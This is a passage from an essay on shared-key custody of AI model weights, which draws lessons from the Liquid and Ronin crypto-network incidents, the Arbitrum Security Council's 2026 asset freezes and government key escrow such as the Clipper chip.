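Requiring three of five keyholders to agree, instead of all five, almost eliminates the holdouts and still stops most obvious misuse. But hidden misuse then usually succeeds, because the one or two keyholders who notice it are too few to block it.

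These keyholders need a chance to convince the others. If an objector's evidence raised the others' chance of recognising the misuse from 40% to 80%, the 3-of-5 rule would block it 94% of the time instead of 32%. A custody agreement could let any keyholder postpone an unlocking once, for a few days, to present their reasons to the rest. A selfish keyholder could also abuse this right, but the most they could charge for not using it is what those few days are worth to the developer.

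## Backup access that removed the protection: the Liquid and Ronin networks

A few days' delay for objections doesn't help keyholders who have lost their keys. A scheme that has to survive such losses needs a second way in, and whoever controls it may be able to bypass everyone else. In 2020, the emergency keys of Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin, became usable while its normal quorum was still working. In 2022, hackers robbed Ronin, a network built for an online game, with the help of a signing permission that should have ended months earlier.

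Both networks use multi-signature control, in which a payment is valid only if enough keys from a fixed list have signed it. Each keyholder signs separately, so the keys never have to be in one place. The comparison with model weights is fairly close, because anyone who gets enough signatures can take the money within minutes and usually keep it.

### How Liquid's time lock works

The company Blockstream developed Liquid so that exchanges and trading firms could move bitcoin faster than on the main Bitcoin network. Customers deposit bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive the same amount of a token called L-BTC, which they can exchange back for bitcoin. Fifteen companies each run a server with a hardware security module that holds one key to the wallet, and a withdrawal needs signatures from 11 of the 15.

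Under this rule, losing five keys would lock up the bitcoin permanently. Blockstream therefore created three emergency keys, any two of which can move the bitcoin. Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* explains that the company holds these keys itself, offline and in different parts of the world.

A time lock is meant to keep the emergency keys unusable in normal times. Each sum in the wallet has its own lock, which the Bitcoin network enforces. Until the lock expires, only 11 operators acting together can spend that sum. After that, two emergency keys are also enough to spend it. The lock on a new deposit lasts 4,032 blocks, or about 28 days, because the network adds a block of payments to its ledger about every ten minutes.

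The operators renew a lock by sending the money from the shared wallet back to itself, which starts a new countdown. Ordinary withdrawals renew some locks, because the leftover money returns to the wallet with a new 14-day lock. If no withdrawal has renewed a lock within seven days, the operators' software should renew it automatically.

The design has an advantage over a recovery path that opens whenever a quorum fails to form. A renewal takes 11 signatures, so it proves that the quorum still exists. Operators who object to a withdrawal can refuse to sign it but keep signing renewals, which keeps the emergency keys locked and prevents Blockstream from overriding their objection by waiting.

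### The lapse of June 2020

On 25 June 2020, the lock on 870 bitcoin expired before the operators renewed it. These were worth about $8 million and made up roughly two fifths of the bitcoin on Liquid. James Prestwich, a developer who had founded the blockchain company Summa, noticed the lapse. According to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*, he announced it publicly because only the holders of the emergency keys could have exploited it.

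Prestwich estimated that the 870 bitcoin were exposed for about an hour. *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (Back, 2020) gave the time as 40 minutes. Adam Back, who leads Blockstream, wrote that nobody had ever accessed the emergency keys. The operators eventually renewed the lock with the usual 11 signatures, and no money was missing.

This happened because the settings in the security modules did not match those in the servers, so some renewals came just after a lock expired instead of before. The 870 bitcoin had been waiting since 11 June, exactly 14 days.

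Blockstream wanted the emergency keys to work only if Liquid had stopped, but a time lock measures how long a sum has stayed in one place. That is usually a good indication of whether the network has stopped. In this case, Liquid was running with its quorum intact, but a software error made the emergency keys usable, as the loss of five keys would have.

Blockstream already knew about the error. Back said the company had postponed a fix when Liquid held little money, and that small sums had briefly unlocked before. Between December 2019 and June 2020, Liquid's holdings grew from 100 bitcoin to more than 2,000. By then pandemic lockdowns had made the repair almost impossible, because each security module has to be updated in person. The company had also limited what it disclosed until it could fix the problem, so customers could not judge the growing risk.

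Blockstream's marketing director told CoinDesk that "the funds are always safe". Prestwich objected that, while the lock was open, "Liquid security became dependent on trusting the company". Prestwich was right. Fetching two offline keys within 40 minutes would have been hard without preparation, but an insider who knew about the error could have predicted when the lock would expire, signed a payment beforehand and sent it as soon as the lock expired.

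By 3 July, operators had installed new software on four servers, when one or two would have been enough to get the renewals done on time. The software now starts renewing each lock seven days before it expires. As a result, if Liquid stops, the emergency keys can be used to take money after seven days instead of the intended 14, which leaves less time to repair a genuine breakdown.

Liquid used up part of that margin during an outage in October 2021. According to Liquid Network's *Liquid Hard Fork Diagnostic Report*, a faulty setting in an upgrade shut down the signing software on six of the 15 servers, leaving nine when 11 were needed. The network stopped for about 22 hours while operators installed a patch, with a technician present at each machine. If the repair had taken more than a week, Blockstream's emergency keys would have become usable. The upgrade was a step towards letting the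 operators reassign or disable those keys.

Liquid Network's *Expanding Transparency* announced that the operators' code is public, so outsiders can now check how the renewals work. The stated waiting time is still easy to misread. In 2020, Liquid's documentation said the emergency keys would work only after 30 days of inactivity. Blockstream's *Liquid Network Frequently Asked Questions* gives 28 days, but that is when the last lock expires, and the first can expire after seven days. Keyholders for a model should ask for the earliest date on which a recovery key could work.

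### Ronin's fifth signature

Ronin connects the game Axie Infinity to Ethereum, a larger cryptocurrency network. Players moved money into the game by depositing it in a "bridge", which held ether (Ethereum's currency) and USDC (a digital dollar). Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine servers called validators. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four validators. Another belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that makes decisions by vote.

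A 5-of-9 rule has the balance Shamir recommended, since it takes five keyholders to unlock and five to block. Ronin chose it because some validators kept falling behind the network, and a higher threshold would have delayed withdrawals.

In November 2021 the game had so many players that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO to help it process free transactions. The DAO added Sky Mavis to a list of parties that could sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

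Hackers then tricked a Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to reach the company's four validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that they got the DAO's signature through the server that Sky Mavis had used for free transactions. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* valued the theft at roughly $625 million. The FBI attributed it to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

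Sky Mavis found out six days later, after a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* criticised. Both withdrawals were on a public ledger, but a public record helps only if somebody reads it. An outsider had publicised Liquid's much smaller problem within a day.

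Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, replaced its validators and started recruiting more. When the bridge reopened in June 2022, an ordinary withdrawal needed signatures from 70% of the validators. Withdrawals of $1 million or more needed 90%, and those of $10 million or more also went through a seven-day human review. Other withdrawals had a combined limit of $50 million a day, though an administrator could reset it. The power to reset the limit deserves the same suspicion as the DAO's old permission, because it also lets someone relax a safeguard for convenience.

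The temporary 8-of-9 rule made theft harder but let any two validators block withdrawals. Sky Mavis, the company whose breach had led to the theft, controlled four validators and could now block withdrawals alone.

The limits reduced the loss in August 2024, when an upgrade caused the bridge to misread how many votes a withdrawal needed. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that well-meaning hackers took about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, the maximum for a single transaction. The bridge held more than $850 million, and its operators paused it about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal. Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's computers serve the same purpose for weights.

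### Counting organisations instead of keys

Eleven-of-fifteen and five-of-nine are nominal quorums, which count keys. The effective quorum is the smallest number of organisations an attacker must control to reach the money by any route, including emergency keys and borrowed permissions. The table assumes each Liquid operator and each validator outside Sky Mavis was otherwise independent.

| Situation | Nominal quorum | Effective quorum |
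|---|---|---|
| Liquid, with its locks in force | 11-of-15 | 11 organisations |
| Liquid, for the 870 bitcoin with an expired lock | 11-of-15 | 1 (Blockstream) |
| Ronin, before the DAO's permission | 5-of-9 | 2 (Sky Mavis and any other) |
| Ronin, from November 2021 until the theft | 5-of-9 | 1 (Sky Mavis) |
| Ronin, after the threshold rose and the permission ended | 8-of-9 | 5 (Sky Mavis and any four others) |

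Ronin's 5-of-9 rule never required more than two organisations to agree, so once Sky Mavis was breached, the forgotten permission removed the only remaining obstacle. Liquid's requirement fell much further, from eleven organisations to one, because its emergency keys had a lower threshold and a single owner.

Some networks count approvals by organisation. One is Base, a network from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its *Security Council* sets out a standard for groups that approve changes to a network's software. Such a group needs at least eight members, a 75% quorum, and enough members from outside the main operator to block a decision. Base requires nine of 12 organisations to agree, so any four can block a change, and Coinbase is only one of the 12.

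Ronin's original rule would have failed the 75% requirement but met the requirement for outsiders. Five validators belonged to organisations other than Sky Mavis, exactly enough to block it. Once Sky Mavis could sign for the DAO, only four independent validators remained, one too few to block it. Repeating this count after every change in permissions would have exposed the problem before the attack.

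Counting organisations still doesn't account for failures with a shared cause, such as a hack that works on all of them. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) calls an outside blocking group "still far from perfect" at protecting against such failures.

### When every signer trusts the same software

Liquid's operators failed together in September 2026, although nobody stole a key. A thief created about 4,000 unbacked L-BTC and exchanged them for bitcoin worth about $320 million.

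Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so its computers rely on mathematical proofs that no amount is negative. Without that check, someone with 10 coins could create one output of 4,010 and another of −4,000, then abandon the negative one. The total would still balance, but the person would have 4,000 extra coins.

Narula (2026), in *Liquid hack*, explains that the software stored the results of earlier checks to save time, and that the attacker got around the check by exploiting an error in this shortcut. Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* infers from the later patch that the software had joined several values into one label without marking where each ended. An unchecked proof could therefore have the same label as one that had already passed, just as 12 followed by 3 and 1 followed by 23 both give 123.

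The attacker sent the new L-BTC to SideSwap, a service with permission to request withdrawals. Eleven of the 15 operators signed the payment as usual because their software had accepted it as valid. The payment removed about 95% of the wallet's funds. Narula argues that even 100,000 operators would not have made a meaningful difference.

That is true if they all run the same software. But some computers on Liquid ran versions without the error and rejected the transaction, according to Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network, Keep $47 Million*. If five of the 15 operators had relied on software that rejected it, the other ten could not have made the payment, so varying the software among operators would have helped more than adding signers.

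Gizmodo also quotes Michael Folkson, a contributor to Bitcoin's software, who called Liquid "effectively single sig" because whoever writes the validity check can move the funds. This is slightly overstated, since operators install updates by hand and could examine them first. But if they install whatever Blockstream sends, as another critic alleged, Folkson's criticism is fair.

Keyholders for model weights could make the same mistake. Suppose the developer supplies the program that shows each keyholder what a request will do. If the program displays a routine restart when the request actually permits copying, all the keyholders may approve it in good faith. Enough keyholders to block a request (three in a 3-of-5 scheme) should therefore check requests with software that the developer neither writes nor updates.

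After Blockstream reported that it had fixed some of the affected computers, the attacker returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 598.5, according to The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026). Narula reports that users still could not withdraw bitcoin on 18 September.

### Expiring permissions and monitored recovery

Liquid and Ronin both became less secure when people did nothing. Liquid's money was exposed because nobody renewed a lock in time, and Ronin's was exposed because nobody cancelled a permission.

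Temporary permissions should expire unless someone renews them. Suppose the developer holds two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme, and an outside keyholder goes on leave and lets the developer's security team operate their device. The developer then controls three shares, enough to unlock the weights. The keyholder's device should automatically reject the team's requests after a set date. If the Axie DAO had granted its permission for 31 days at a time, the permission would have expired by the end of January 2022 at the latest, seven weeks before the theft.

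An expiry date does not stop an attacker who is inside while the permission is valid, so a temporary permission should never give one organisation enough shares to unlock the weights. In this example, the keyholder should choose a deputy outside the developer.

Recovery keys can't follow the same rule, because they have to work when keyholders have died or lost their devices and can't act to open the recovery path. Some form of inaction has to trigger it instead, so someone has to watch for it opening at the wrong time.

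The monitor should check the lock itself, since Liquid was running normally when its lock failed. Every keyholder could receive the date when the recovery keys will start to work, and an alarm several days before. Keyholders could also regularly submit a recovery request that the system should reject. If the system accepted it, they would learn of the fault before someone else found it. The test would need to use a dummy key instead of the one that protects the weights.

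A developer would also need a clock it could not change. The Bitcoin network enforces Liquid's locks, so neither Blockstream nor the operators can shorten one that is already running. For weights, the countdown would probably run in a security module, and an insider who could reset the module's clock could open the recovery path early. Independent recovery keyholders who check the date themselves would be a better safeguard than three keys held by the developer.

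The countdown should not depend on whether anyone is using the model. Liquid produced no blocks for more than two days after the 2026 theft, and a developer might reasonably suspend a dangerous model for months. If inactivity counted as a sign of lost keys, a safety pause would eventually open the recovery path. Keyholders could instead reset the countdown by proving that they still have working shares, which they can do without agreeing to unlock anything.

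## Emergency powers in use: the Arbitrum Security Council in 2026

Liquid's emergency keys and Ronin's leftover permission became dangerous through neglect. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, has a twelve-member Security Council that is meant to be ready for emergencies at all times. If nine members agree, the council can act without the network's usual votes. It used this power twice in 2026 to take stolen money from an address without that address's key.

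### Forty-nine days or nine signatures

The Arbitrum DAO, made up of people who hold ARB tokens and the delegates they choose, votes on changes to the network. The most important changes need a "constitutional" proposal, which takes about seven weeks. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the stages. The proposal goes through a week of discussion and then a week-long non-binding poll. Three days later, a two-week binding vote begins, and its result takes effect about 18 days after it ends. The binding vote needs a quorum of between 150 million and 450 million ARB, depending on how many tokens are delegated.

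Seven weeks is too long to wait if someone has found a way to steal from the network, so nine council members can replace Arbitrum's core contracts, the programs on Ethereum that control it, with no delay. Token holders vote in council elections every six months, according to Particle News' *Arbitrum council freezes 71 million in ETH linked to KelpDAO exploit*.

Arbitrum's constitution, as published in 2023, allows the Security Council to take emergency action only in a true security emergency, such as a critical flaw that threatens the network. The council must publish a full report afterwards.

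Some of the council's work clearly fits that description. In October 2025 it fixed a software bug about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, raised the alarm (12:23pm to 2:30pm, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025)). In May 2026 it repaired the contract that enforces the waiting period, almost three days after the first warning (*Security Council Emergency Action* (2026)). That flaw affected the right to submit proposals to the contract, so an attacker could probably have used it to stop token holders from changing the network. Neither flaw put any funds at risk.

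### How the council moved the stolen ether

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million in rsETH from the bridge that links Kelp to other networks. The theft also left Aave, a lending service, with up to $230 million in bad debt, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. The thieves moved part of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* by the law firm Travers Smith.

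Law enforcement gave Arbitrum information about the thief's identity. The council did not ask token holders first, because a public vote could have alerted the thief and given them time to move the money.

An ordinary transfer on Arbitrum needs a signature made with the private key of the address that holds the money. The council didn't have that key, so it used the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The Inbox normally identifies the sender of each message, and Arbitrum's computers rely on this. In its own account of the April action, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council describes three steps:

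1. It replaced the Inbox's code with a version that had one extra function, which could pass on a message as if it came from someone else.
2. It sent a message in the name of the thief's address, transferring the ether to a new address ending in 0DA0.
3. It put the original code back.

Arbitrum contributors had prepared the instructions, and council members checked them before signing. All three steps happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so either all or none would take effect, and nobody else could use the extra function in between. Nobody has a private key for the new address.

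Reports disagree about the date of the freeze. The council's post gives it as 11:26pm Eastern time on 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on 20 April and mentions an announcement late on Monday night, which was 20 April. 11:26pm Eastern time on 20 April was 3:26am on 21 April in UTC, so the council's post seems to combine the UTC date with the New York time. The freeze therefore came about two days after the theft.

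### What the same nine keys could have done

The council took money from one address without affecting other users, but the method would have worked on any address. Robby Greenfield, who replied to the council's post, called it "a general-purpose power embedded in the upgrade authority". Removing the extra function afterwards changed little, because the same nine people could add it again.

The council also announced that only a governance vote could release the ether. The council has accepted this rule, but the technology doesn't enforce it. When the crypto exchange Binance later asked for other frozen funds back, it proposed temporarily changing the Inbox and sending a transfer from the 0DA0 address, as the council had done with the thief's address. Nine council members could presumably do the same without a governance vote.

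| Action | Within the council's mandate? | Can nine members do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw in Arbitrum's software | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze money that thieves stole elsewhere | Disputed | Yes |
| Release the frozen money without a vote | No | Yes |
| Take an ordinary user's money | No | Yes |

The main protection against the last two is that people would notice and object, but they would have to look in the right place. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), which draws on an analysis posted to a forum for Ethereum developers, explains that the usual check of which code a contract is running would show no lasting change, because the council restored the original code within the same transaction. Only the event log shows the brief replacement. Someone auditing the service that releases a model's key would also need a complete log of changes, since a monthly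 inspection could miss a change that lasted a second.

### The argument over the freeze

Most people who replied on the council's forum were glad that it had acted, including several who worried about the precedent. Greenfield compared the council with Aave, where changes to risk settings required an ordinary vote. By Greenfield's account, that vote was too slow to limit the damage from the same theft, while about $8 billion was exposed. Another participant praised the council's approach as a middle way between no emergency procedure and unrestricted keys for administrators. That description fits the council's conduct in April better than it fits the keys, which have few technical restrictions.

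The critics mostly wanted rules. One asked whether a freeze requires a request from the authorities, and how soon a vote must follow. Another complained that the council had no published criteria for using the power, and wanted a policy specifying who could request emergency action and what would justify bypassing a vote. The constitution does set a standard, so this complaint is slightly overstated, but the standard doesn't clearly cover the April case. Arbitrum's software had worked correctly. The theft happened on Kelp's bridge, and the thieves then moved some of the money to Arbitrum. If that counts as a security emergency, so might almost any large crime whose proceeds pass through the network.

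The best argument for the freeze is that waiting would probably have lost the money for good, while token holders could reverse a mistaken freeze later. Stopping a model is similar, since keyholders can restart it if the alarm was false. Emergency access to weights is different, because someone could copy them and nobody could undo that.

The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* reports a further objection that if the council can freeze a North Korean hacker's money, someone can later compel it to freeze anyone's. Within two weeks, lawyers were using the courts to control the frozen ether.

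### North Korea's creditors claim the ether

On 1 May, the American lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice and three writs on Arbitrum's governance forum. A federal court in New York had authorized him to serve the DAO this way. His clients had won judgments against North Korea for acts including the abduction and murder of a pastor and an airport shooting that killed Puerto Rican pilgrims. The three judgments named in the notice total about $877 million before interest, and North Korea has paid none of it.

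Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, reproduced the notice in full. Three lawyers signed it, rather than a judge, but it warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court. It forbade the DAO to transfer any property in which North Korea had an interest, and it named the balance at the 0DA0 address. Such a notice can last for a year.

The creditors argued that the ether now belonged to North Korea because investigators had publicly blamed the Kelp theft on the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers who had robbed Ronin. Aave LLC, a company that helps develop the lending service, replied in an emergency motion on 4 May that a thief does not own what he steals. It also argued that nobody had proved North Korea was responsible, as The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports. Aave's objection seems strong. The ether was meant to help repay the victims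 of the theft, so if the creditors won, those victims would be paying for injuries done to a different group of victims.

The freeze had made the creditors' claim practical, because the council had put the ether under the DAO's control and so given them someone to serve with a court order. An order would have achieved nothing while only the thief could move the ether. A commentator quoted by ForkLog said the council had not helped the DAO by giving the lawyers a large amount of North Korean assets to seize.

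The same lawyers had already pursued Circle and Tether, which issue digital dollars, for a similar reason. In February, they told the court in their *Letter-Motion to Consolidate 25-mc-527 with other related actions* (2026) that the two companies were "capable of turning over crypto assets". They added that they would also pursue any others they found holding such assets.

In early May, while the notice was in force, Arbitrum's delegates voted overwhelmingly in the non-binding poll to release the ether to a recovery effort led by Aave. A binding vote still had to follow. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* predicted that the court restriction would block the transfer.

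On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett issued a compromise order that allowed the DAO to vote on the transfer and carry it out. The order protected voters and whoever started the transaction from being found in breach of the notice. In return, Aave LLC agreed to obey the notice as if the creditors had served it on the company directly. The delegates' proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP*, was then amended to send the ether to a wallet that Aave LLC controls, and the binding vote opened a few days later.

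The compromise replaced a loose association of voters with a registered company that had promised to obey the court. Garnett did not decide who owns the ether or whether the creditors must post a $300 million bond, as Aave had demanded. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) gives 22 May as the deadline for further written arguments and 5 June as the new hearing date.

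### The second freeze

The council used its override again after thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. At 8:08am Hong Kong time on 30 October (29 October in New York), it froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth roughly $31 million at 2 November prices. It acted within about a day of the theft, compared with about two days in April.

Returning the money has been much slower. Binance posted its proposal on 5 November, and the vote reached its quorum on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favour. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a wait of at least 18 days, so the money can't move before about 22 December even if the proposal passes. The price of ether fell by 30% between 2 November and 3 December, so a delay can cost the rightful owner a lot of money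 even when everyone agrees who the owner is.

Binance also went to court to get its money back. Firms holding frozen funds had wanted a formal legal basis before returning them, and in November Binance obtained an order telling 18 of them to keep the assets frozen (Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026)). At a hearing on 1 December, the judge approved a six-week deadline for holders to hand over assets. Binance's lawyer told the court that the exchange had agreed in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation. One firm in Singapore had refused to cooperate without a local court order or police request, and the judge allowed Binance to seek enforcement there (Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026)).

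A legal order can therefore protect keyholders as well as restrict them. It gives an honest keyholder a defence if they are later accused of paying the wrong person.

### Emergency keys for a model

A developer could easily recreate the gap between the council's mandate and its power. Suppose a model's main key needs five of seven outside keyholders, while an emergency committee of five of the developer's engineers can install urgent patches on the hardware security module that releases the data key, with approval from any three. Their written instructions cover only security repairs, but three of them could approve a patch that makes the module send out the data key, which would give them the weights without any keyholder's agreement.

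A safer design would give the emergency committee a short list of fixed commands, such as stopping every running copy or restarting the last version that the keyholders approved. The designers could then work out the most harm anyone could do with each command. Only the full quorum could change the list or the module's software.

The drawback of a fixed list is that nobody can foresee every emergency. Both of the council's software repairs needed new code, so a fixed list would not have helped. A developer facing an unexpected flaw would have to stop the model until a quorum approved a patch. For most models that is better than giving a small group general power over the weights, but customers who depended on the model would suffer an outage. A developer with such customers should arrange to reach its keyholders within hours, which is better than giving three people general power over the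 weights.

Published criteria can't stop members who have decided to ignore them, but they still let outsiders recognise a breach and help an honest committee refuse a request from its own chief executive.

### Keyholders within reach of a court

A keyholder who faces punishment for disobeying a court no longer decides freely, so a legal order can be a form of capture. It differs from theft or bribery because honest people are the most likely to give in to it. The order may also be right, as when a judge stops a developer from unlocking a model recklessly. However, conspirators who controlled the courts could obtain the same kind of order, and a keyholder who had promised to obey every order would be no obstacle to them.

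A court could stop Arbitrum's council from acting by ordering four of its members not to sign, but it would have to order nine to sign to make the council act. The table makes the same comparison for the schemes discussed earlier. Its last column gives the minimum number of countries the keyholders must be spread across so that no country has enough of them to block or force action.

| Scheme | Keyholders a court must control to force an unlocking | Keyholders it must control to prevent one | Countries needed |
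|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9-of-12 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

In a 5-of-7 scheme, for example, three keyholders can block access, so no country should have more than two, and the seven should be spread across at least four countries. Four may not be enough, because a keyholder who lives in Switzerland but works for an American company, or has savings in an American bank, may be within reach of courts in both countries. Courts in different countries can also cooperate, as Binance hopes those in Abu Dhabi and Singapore will.

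Spreading the keyholders also doesn't protect the developer, because a court in the developer's country could forbid it to run the model even if every keyholder agreed.

Keeping the keyholders anonymous would make them harder to threaten, but it would also make bribery harder to detect. Someone could still deliver an order to them. Binance sent legal notices to tens of thousands of cryptocurrency wallets by attaching them to payments of zero, and reached all but ten. Such notices make it hard for the owners to claim that nobody told them, though they may never obey.

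Garnett's compromise would be hard to repeat with weights. The judge could let the ether move because whoever received it would hold all of it, under the same restriction. A developer that receives unlocked weights can copy them, and an order not to use them depends entirely on the developer's honesty. The compromise could work for a single share of the key, however. If a keyholder under a court order wanted to resign, the court could let a successor who accepted the same order take over the share.

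A custody agreement can at least require keyholders to tell one another about any legal order as soon as the law allows, and provide money for a lawyer to contest it. It should also deal with personal liability. Binance promised unlimited compensation to council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, if returning the money got them into legal trouble. Such a promise is reasonable when the claim to the money is good, but this one came from the party that wanted the money released. If a developer protected its keyholders from lawsuits only when they approved a request, refusing would be riskier for them than approving. An independent fund should cover approvals and refusals on the same terms.

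## Recovery for outsiders and recovery for owners: government key escrow and Apple's keychain

North Korea's creditors could go to court over the stolen ether only after Arbitrum's council had frozen it. In 1993 the US government proposed to secure its access in advance, by having government agencies hold a copy of the key to each encrypted telephone from the time it was made. This arrangement is called key escrow: someone else holds a copy of a key and releases it on agreed conditions. Apple also uses escrow, so that customers who lose their phones can recover their saved passwords, but it has tried to prevent anyone else, including its own staff, from using it.

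### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip. AT&T switched to it, and the government promised to buy many of the new devices. Companies could also export products containing the chip, while the government restricted exports of other strong encryption.

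Each chip had a permanent key, and two escrow agencies each held one share of it. For every call, the chips at both ends set up a shared temporary key. Each chip then sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. Investigators tapping the line could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their shares, rebuild the permanent key and use it to decrypt the temporary one.

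This was a 2-of-2 scheme, simpler than Shamir's. Suppose the permanent key is 1011. The manufacturer gives one agency a random share, say 0110, and the other agency 1101. The key has a 1 where the shares differ and a 0 where they match. Neither share alone gives any information about the key, and either agency could block access by refusing. But once investigators had rebuilt a chip's permanent key, they could also decrypt every other call they had recorded from that chip, and only procedures could limit them to the calls a warrant covered.

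Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed how to bypass the escrow in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A chip wouldn't decrypt a call until it had received a valid block from the other chip. It couldn't check whether the block contained the right temporary key, because it didn't have the other chip's permanent key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so someone could try meaningless blocks until one passed. The call would still have strong encryption, but the escrow agencies' shares would be useless for decrypting it.

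NIST (1994) replied that the design still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications that police could tap with legal authority. Blaze's method let users evade the escrow, though it did not let eavesdroppers listen to anyone. Evasion was a serious problem because the system was aimed at people with something to hide.

Blaze doubts that a better checksum would have saved Clipper. The agencies' database of keys would have been an attractive target, and buyers had to pay for a special chip just as encryption software was becoming almost free. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip. The government tried several successors under the name "key recovery" and gave up around 2000, after pressure from industry and resistance from some allies.

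### What owners and investigators need

Supporters of these successors argued that businesses needed key recovery too, because an employee might lose the key to important files. Eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, examined this claim in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) and concluded that owners and governments wanted almost incompatible things.

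Owners recover keys occasionally, usually among a few colleagues who know one another, and nobody needs to hide it. They need to recover a key only when it protects stored data that they can't reproduce. They never need to recover a lost signing key, because they can cancel it and issue another, as IANA would do in most of its disaster plans.

The US government wanted access without the owner's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of a request. It wanted to decrypt conversations as well as files. The country had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask. A service that has to answer so quickly must keep its keys within easy reach, and its staff have little time to check whether a request is genuine. If someone misuses a key, the owner is most likely to notice and object, but secrecy keeps the owner from finding out.

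Splitting the keys would help less than it seems. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the two-hour deadline would still require a system for assembling the shares quickly, and an attacker could target that system or the whole key once it was assembled. They objected to using secret sharing for access that had to be fast and secret, but in the same report they listed it among the sensible ways for a business to protect its own stored data.

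All eleven reconvened, with four new co-authors, when the American and British governments revived the idea. By then more evidence had come from telephone networks, where the law already required access for wiretaps. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how unknown attackers used the wiretapping system in a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. When the NSA tested switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one.

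The Greek case shows that outsiders can take over access built for the police and use it for months unnoticed. It involved no split key, and it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

### The case for lawful access

In a speech that the 2015 article quotes, James Comey, then director of the FBI, asked for a "front door, with clarity and transparency", which investigators would open with court orders. He rejected the word "backdoor" and argued that building access in from the start would be safer than improvising it later.

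The British government made the democratic argument in November 2026. Its spokesperson said that a judge can authorize the police to search a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that "the online world is no different" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). On this view, elected governments and judges should decide what the police can reach, and a technology company should not take that decision from them by changing its product.

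The government can also point out that Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and photos under iCloud's standard settings, and has given the police lawful help for years. Blanket warnings that such access can't be secured are therefore hard to accept. But one weakness in the comparison with a house is that officers have to go there to search it, and opening one door doesn't open the others in the street. Someone who stole a company's master key could read many accounts without the owners noticing.

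It is also uncertain how much the police lose without such access. Blaze noted that American investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in one year, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures are more than 15 years old and concern live wiretaps, so they are weak evidence about locked phones or encrypted backups today.

A government might make the democratic argument about AI too, and object that private keyholders can refuse to unlock a model that courts or ministers consider essential. Shared custody doesn't have to put weights beyond the law, since a judge can order keyholders to use their shares. The keyholders would know about the order and could contest it, and it would be carried out through the normal quorum, without a separate, secret way in.

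### How Apple returns a lost keychain

iCloud Keychain stores a customer's passwords in encrypted form. If the customer loses every device, they also lose the keys needed to read it, so Apple keeps those keys in an encrypted escrow record. Groups of hardware security modules, called clusters, protect the records. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, part of its current security guide, describes the recovery:

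1. The customer signs in with their account password and responds to a text message sent to their registered phone number.
2. They enter their iCloud security code. A cryptographic protocol lets the cluster confirm that they know the code without sending the code itself to Apple.
3. Each module in the cluster checks independently that the customer has attempts left.
4. If a majority of the modules agree, the cluster decrypts the escrow record and sends it to the customer's new device.
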